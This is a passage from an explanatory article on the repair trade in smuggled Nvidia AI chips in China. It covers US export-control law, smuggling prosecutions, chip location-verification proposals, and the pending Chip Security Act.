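Prices are the best evidence against the economic part of Nvidia's claim. Sellers in China ask five to six times the US price for a B300 server. Scarcity explains much of that premium, but few buyers would pay it for a machine they expected to be unusable. The lack of Nvidia support is better seen as an extra cost of owning a smuggled chip, which local repair reduces.

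Withholding service is more effective when owners can't get it elsewhere. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to get US permission to service restricted tools in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A small workshop is much less likely to be able to maintain an ASML machine than to resolder a circuit board.

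Nvidia still makes its argument about support but has added one about scale. In March 2026 it called unlawful diversion to China a "losing proposition", according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). In October the Israeli security firm Lava said it had identified 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Nvidia responded that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

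Those 32 chips would fill only four servers. Lava could not tell where they physically were, and they might belong to one of China Telecom's customers, so the discovery is weak evidence about the scale of smuggling. Smuggled chips may be "a drop in the bucket" compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but Epoch AI's estimate would make them about a fifth of all the Nvidia AI chips China had acquired by the end of 2025.

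Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China, Faisal reports.

### Does repairing a smuggled chip break US law?

Repairing these chips is legal in China, but the US claims jurisdiction over them wherever they are. Under General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 15 CFR 736.2(b)(10), nobody may buy, store, use, sell "or otherwise service" an item subject to the regulations, knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. Section 764.2(e) makes the same conduct a violation.

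The ban also applies to non-Americans. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a related section on goods for Libya, restates it as covering "a non-U.S. Third Party". Abdelhady quotes the principle behind this, "the law follows the goods", in *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions*.

A repairer can breach US export rules without having seen the smuggler's paperwork. According to the law firm Crowell's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations*, the standard is whether someone knew or should have known, and officials can infer knowledge from the circumstances. The chip's model is one such circumstance. Nvidia could never sell the H100 in China without a licence, so a Shenzhen technician repairing one has good reason to suspect a violation. Unless the chip had a licence, knowingly servicing it almost certainly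 breaches the rules.

The owner of an A100, A800 or H800, however, may have bought it lawfully. If so, there is no earlier violation for the repairer to know about. Whether a repair breaks US law can therefore depend on how the owner got the chip.

Section 740.10, the licence exception for servicing and replacement parts, does not exempt H100 repairers. It lets exporters send replacement parts for equipment that left the United States lawfully, and licence exceptions do not override General Prohibition Ten. That prohibition also helps explain why Nvidia can't service smuggled chips. Even for a lawfully bought A100, sending a new chip to China as a replacement would be another export of a restricted product.

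US export controls would be hard to enforce against a Shenzhen workshop. US agents have no power to search it or arrest its owner, and the Chinese authorities have little reason to help punish repairs that are legal in China. BIS could put the firm on its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it goods covered by US export controls. But this would do limited damage to a business that salvages its parts from dead boards already in China.

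Prosecutors could charge a repair shop's owner, who would then risk arrest when traveling to the United States or a country willing to extradite. The United States could also put pressure on banks, since Crowell reads the BIS guidance as suggesting that institutions that finance or service prohibited exports risk liability themselves. But that pressure might not affect a shop whose customers pay in yuan through Chinese banks.

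US export controls are easier to enforce against suppliers outside China. The parts supplier in the United States who spoke to GamersNexus could be taken to court there if the processors shipped to China need a licence.

Public prosecutions have concentrated on shipments. All five cases in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) are about moving equipment into China. That priority is sensible, because a smuggling case can involve hundreds of millions of dollars, while a workshop earns at most about $2,800 per repair.

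### Why do export licences miss chips already in use?

An export licence is a check on a transaction. The exporter states who will receive the goods and where, and officials or the seller's own staff judge whether that information is credible. The process does not show where the chip is a year later.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes how smugglers used front companies to buy the hardware legally from US suppliers. The paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people in the four cases, and two have pleaded guilty.

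The case of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, has the clearest connection to the repair trade. Its owner was arrested on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that the servers contained A100s and H100s, among other GPUs.

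Prosecutors say an alleged $300 million GPU server smuggling scheme ran through Malaysia and Singapore from 2023 to 2024. In one alleged deal, the solution provider owner arrested in the case ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). That is about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a GPU if each server held eight. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 GPUs.

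If the allegations are true, those chips had been in China for about two years or more by the time of the arrest. Reuters' sources say GPUs start to need repair at around that age. The prosecution may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't stop the chips from working, and local repair can keep them working for longer.

In a March 2026 indictment, prosecutors accuse three people at the US server maker Supermicro of helping to send at least $2.5 billion of servers to China. Choudhury reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. The allegation points to a weakness in physical inspections, because an inspector who only counts servers can't be sure that the right chips are inside them.

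### What could location verification add?

Location verification would let a chip's owner show roughly where the chip is, or at least that it is not in a barred country. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because networks are often slow for innocent reasons.

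Those innocent delays are what an evader needs. To avoid rejecting honest chips, the checker has to accept replies somewhat slower than the fastest possible one. An operator can use that slack to keep a chip in China and relay its messages through a permitted country. Rajaraman and colleagues express the longest relay that can escape notice as:

hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

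Their own design puts a 5G radio inside the GPU package, so that the messages bypass the server's software. In simulations, the timing of unrelayed replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, which by the formula could hide a relay of about 260 km. The checker rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away; with ordinary 5G, it did so only at 2,000 km. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so even the ordinary 5G check might expose a relay between them. Hanoi is less than 900 km from Shenzhen, so a relay between those cities might pass the ordinary 5G check but fail theirs. The simulated cell had no other traffic, though, and nobody has built the chip.

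Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, is software that customers use to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, based outside the United States. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

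Tampering is a bigger worry than precision. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs and controls the software, and so can disable or remove it. Missing reports would still be useful, though. If 500 GPUs in a Malaysian data center stopped reporting in the same week, Nvidia could ask to see them and hold back the customer's next order. Investigators currently piece diversions together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

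Location verification would do little about the chips now being repaired in Shenzhen. Nvidia sold them without requiring it, and their owners have no reason to install a tracking program. Nvidia could add a location check to new drivers, but owners could keep using the old ones. Verification would instead help catch future diversions before the chips have spent years in use.

Only a lock in the chip could stop a smuggled GPU from working. In the 5G design, the chip computes only while it holds a short-lived permission, which it renews by passing a location check. Chips in permitted locations also fail occasionally, so a failure only pauses the chip until it next passes.

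Repair shops might also be able to remove such a lock. Technicians who can move a GPU package to a donor board could discard a tracker fitted to the original board. A lock inside the package would be much harder to remove, and the 5G design depends on the assumption that nobody can tamper with the package.

### How close is the Chip Security Act to becoming law?

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the repair story appeared. The week the story appeared, the Trump administration also backed the idea of tracking chips, according to the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The bill then went more than a year without a path through Congress.

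Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signed off on attaching them. According to Faisal, this was the last approval they needed.

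As of early December 2026, none of this is law. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. That looks a little low if he gave the figure before Scott's approval.

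Under the Act, the Commerce Department would have to make companies track the location of advanced AI chips sent overseas or monitor their inventories. The draft allows for facility inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Front companies already sign false statements, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled an inspector, so a version of the rule without location signals might change little.

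The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, raised the main technical objection in March 2026, when it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster, at least for checks that run in software. It is fair, however, to call the checks untested against an owner determined to defeat them.

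Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that chip controls should be left out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. Tracking would somewhat inconvenience honest customers, and some might prefer a supplier that doesn't require it. The inconvenience is easier to justify for large data centers, which already monitor their GPUs closely, than for small buyers.

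Nvidia has tightened its own rules. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The company is also creating a chief compliance officer position. These steps followed reports in October that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*).

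### Will legal H200s reduce the demand for repairs?

The United States now considers licences for sales of the H200 to China case by case. A steady legal supply of a chip so similar to the H100 would weaken the repair trade, because owners of broken H100s could buy a good replacement and Nvidia could presumably service the chips it had sold under licence.

Even so, with an H200 at $30,000, a $2,800 repair would be worth trying if it had about a one-in-ten chance of success. The A100 repair business is more vulnerable to new supply. If used A100s fell back to their old price, a repair at the top fee would again hardly be worth the money.

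Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for advanced chips and would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, for at least 18 months.

Like US export controls, China's own restrictions on new chips give owners of old ones more reason to repair them. A100 server prices had tripled by June 2026, after a customs freeze and a crackdown on smuggling.

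Rented computing could reduce the demand for repairs in China, since a Chinese company that uses GPUs in Malaysia over the internet leaves repairs to the data center. But the Commerce Department has new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide, and the AI Overwatch Act also targets the practice. If those limits work, more Chinese companies will depend on the chips already in China.

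The shops' work will also change as newer chips age. Chinese buyers were turning to smuggled B200s in 2025. If the two-to-five-year estimate from Reuters' sources is right, many of those chips will need their first repairs between 2027 and 2030.
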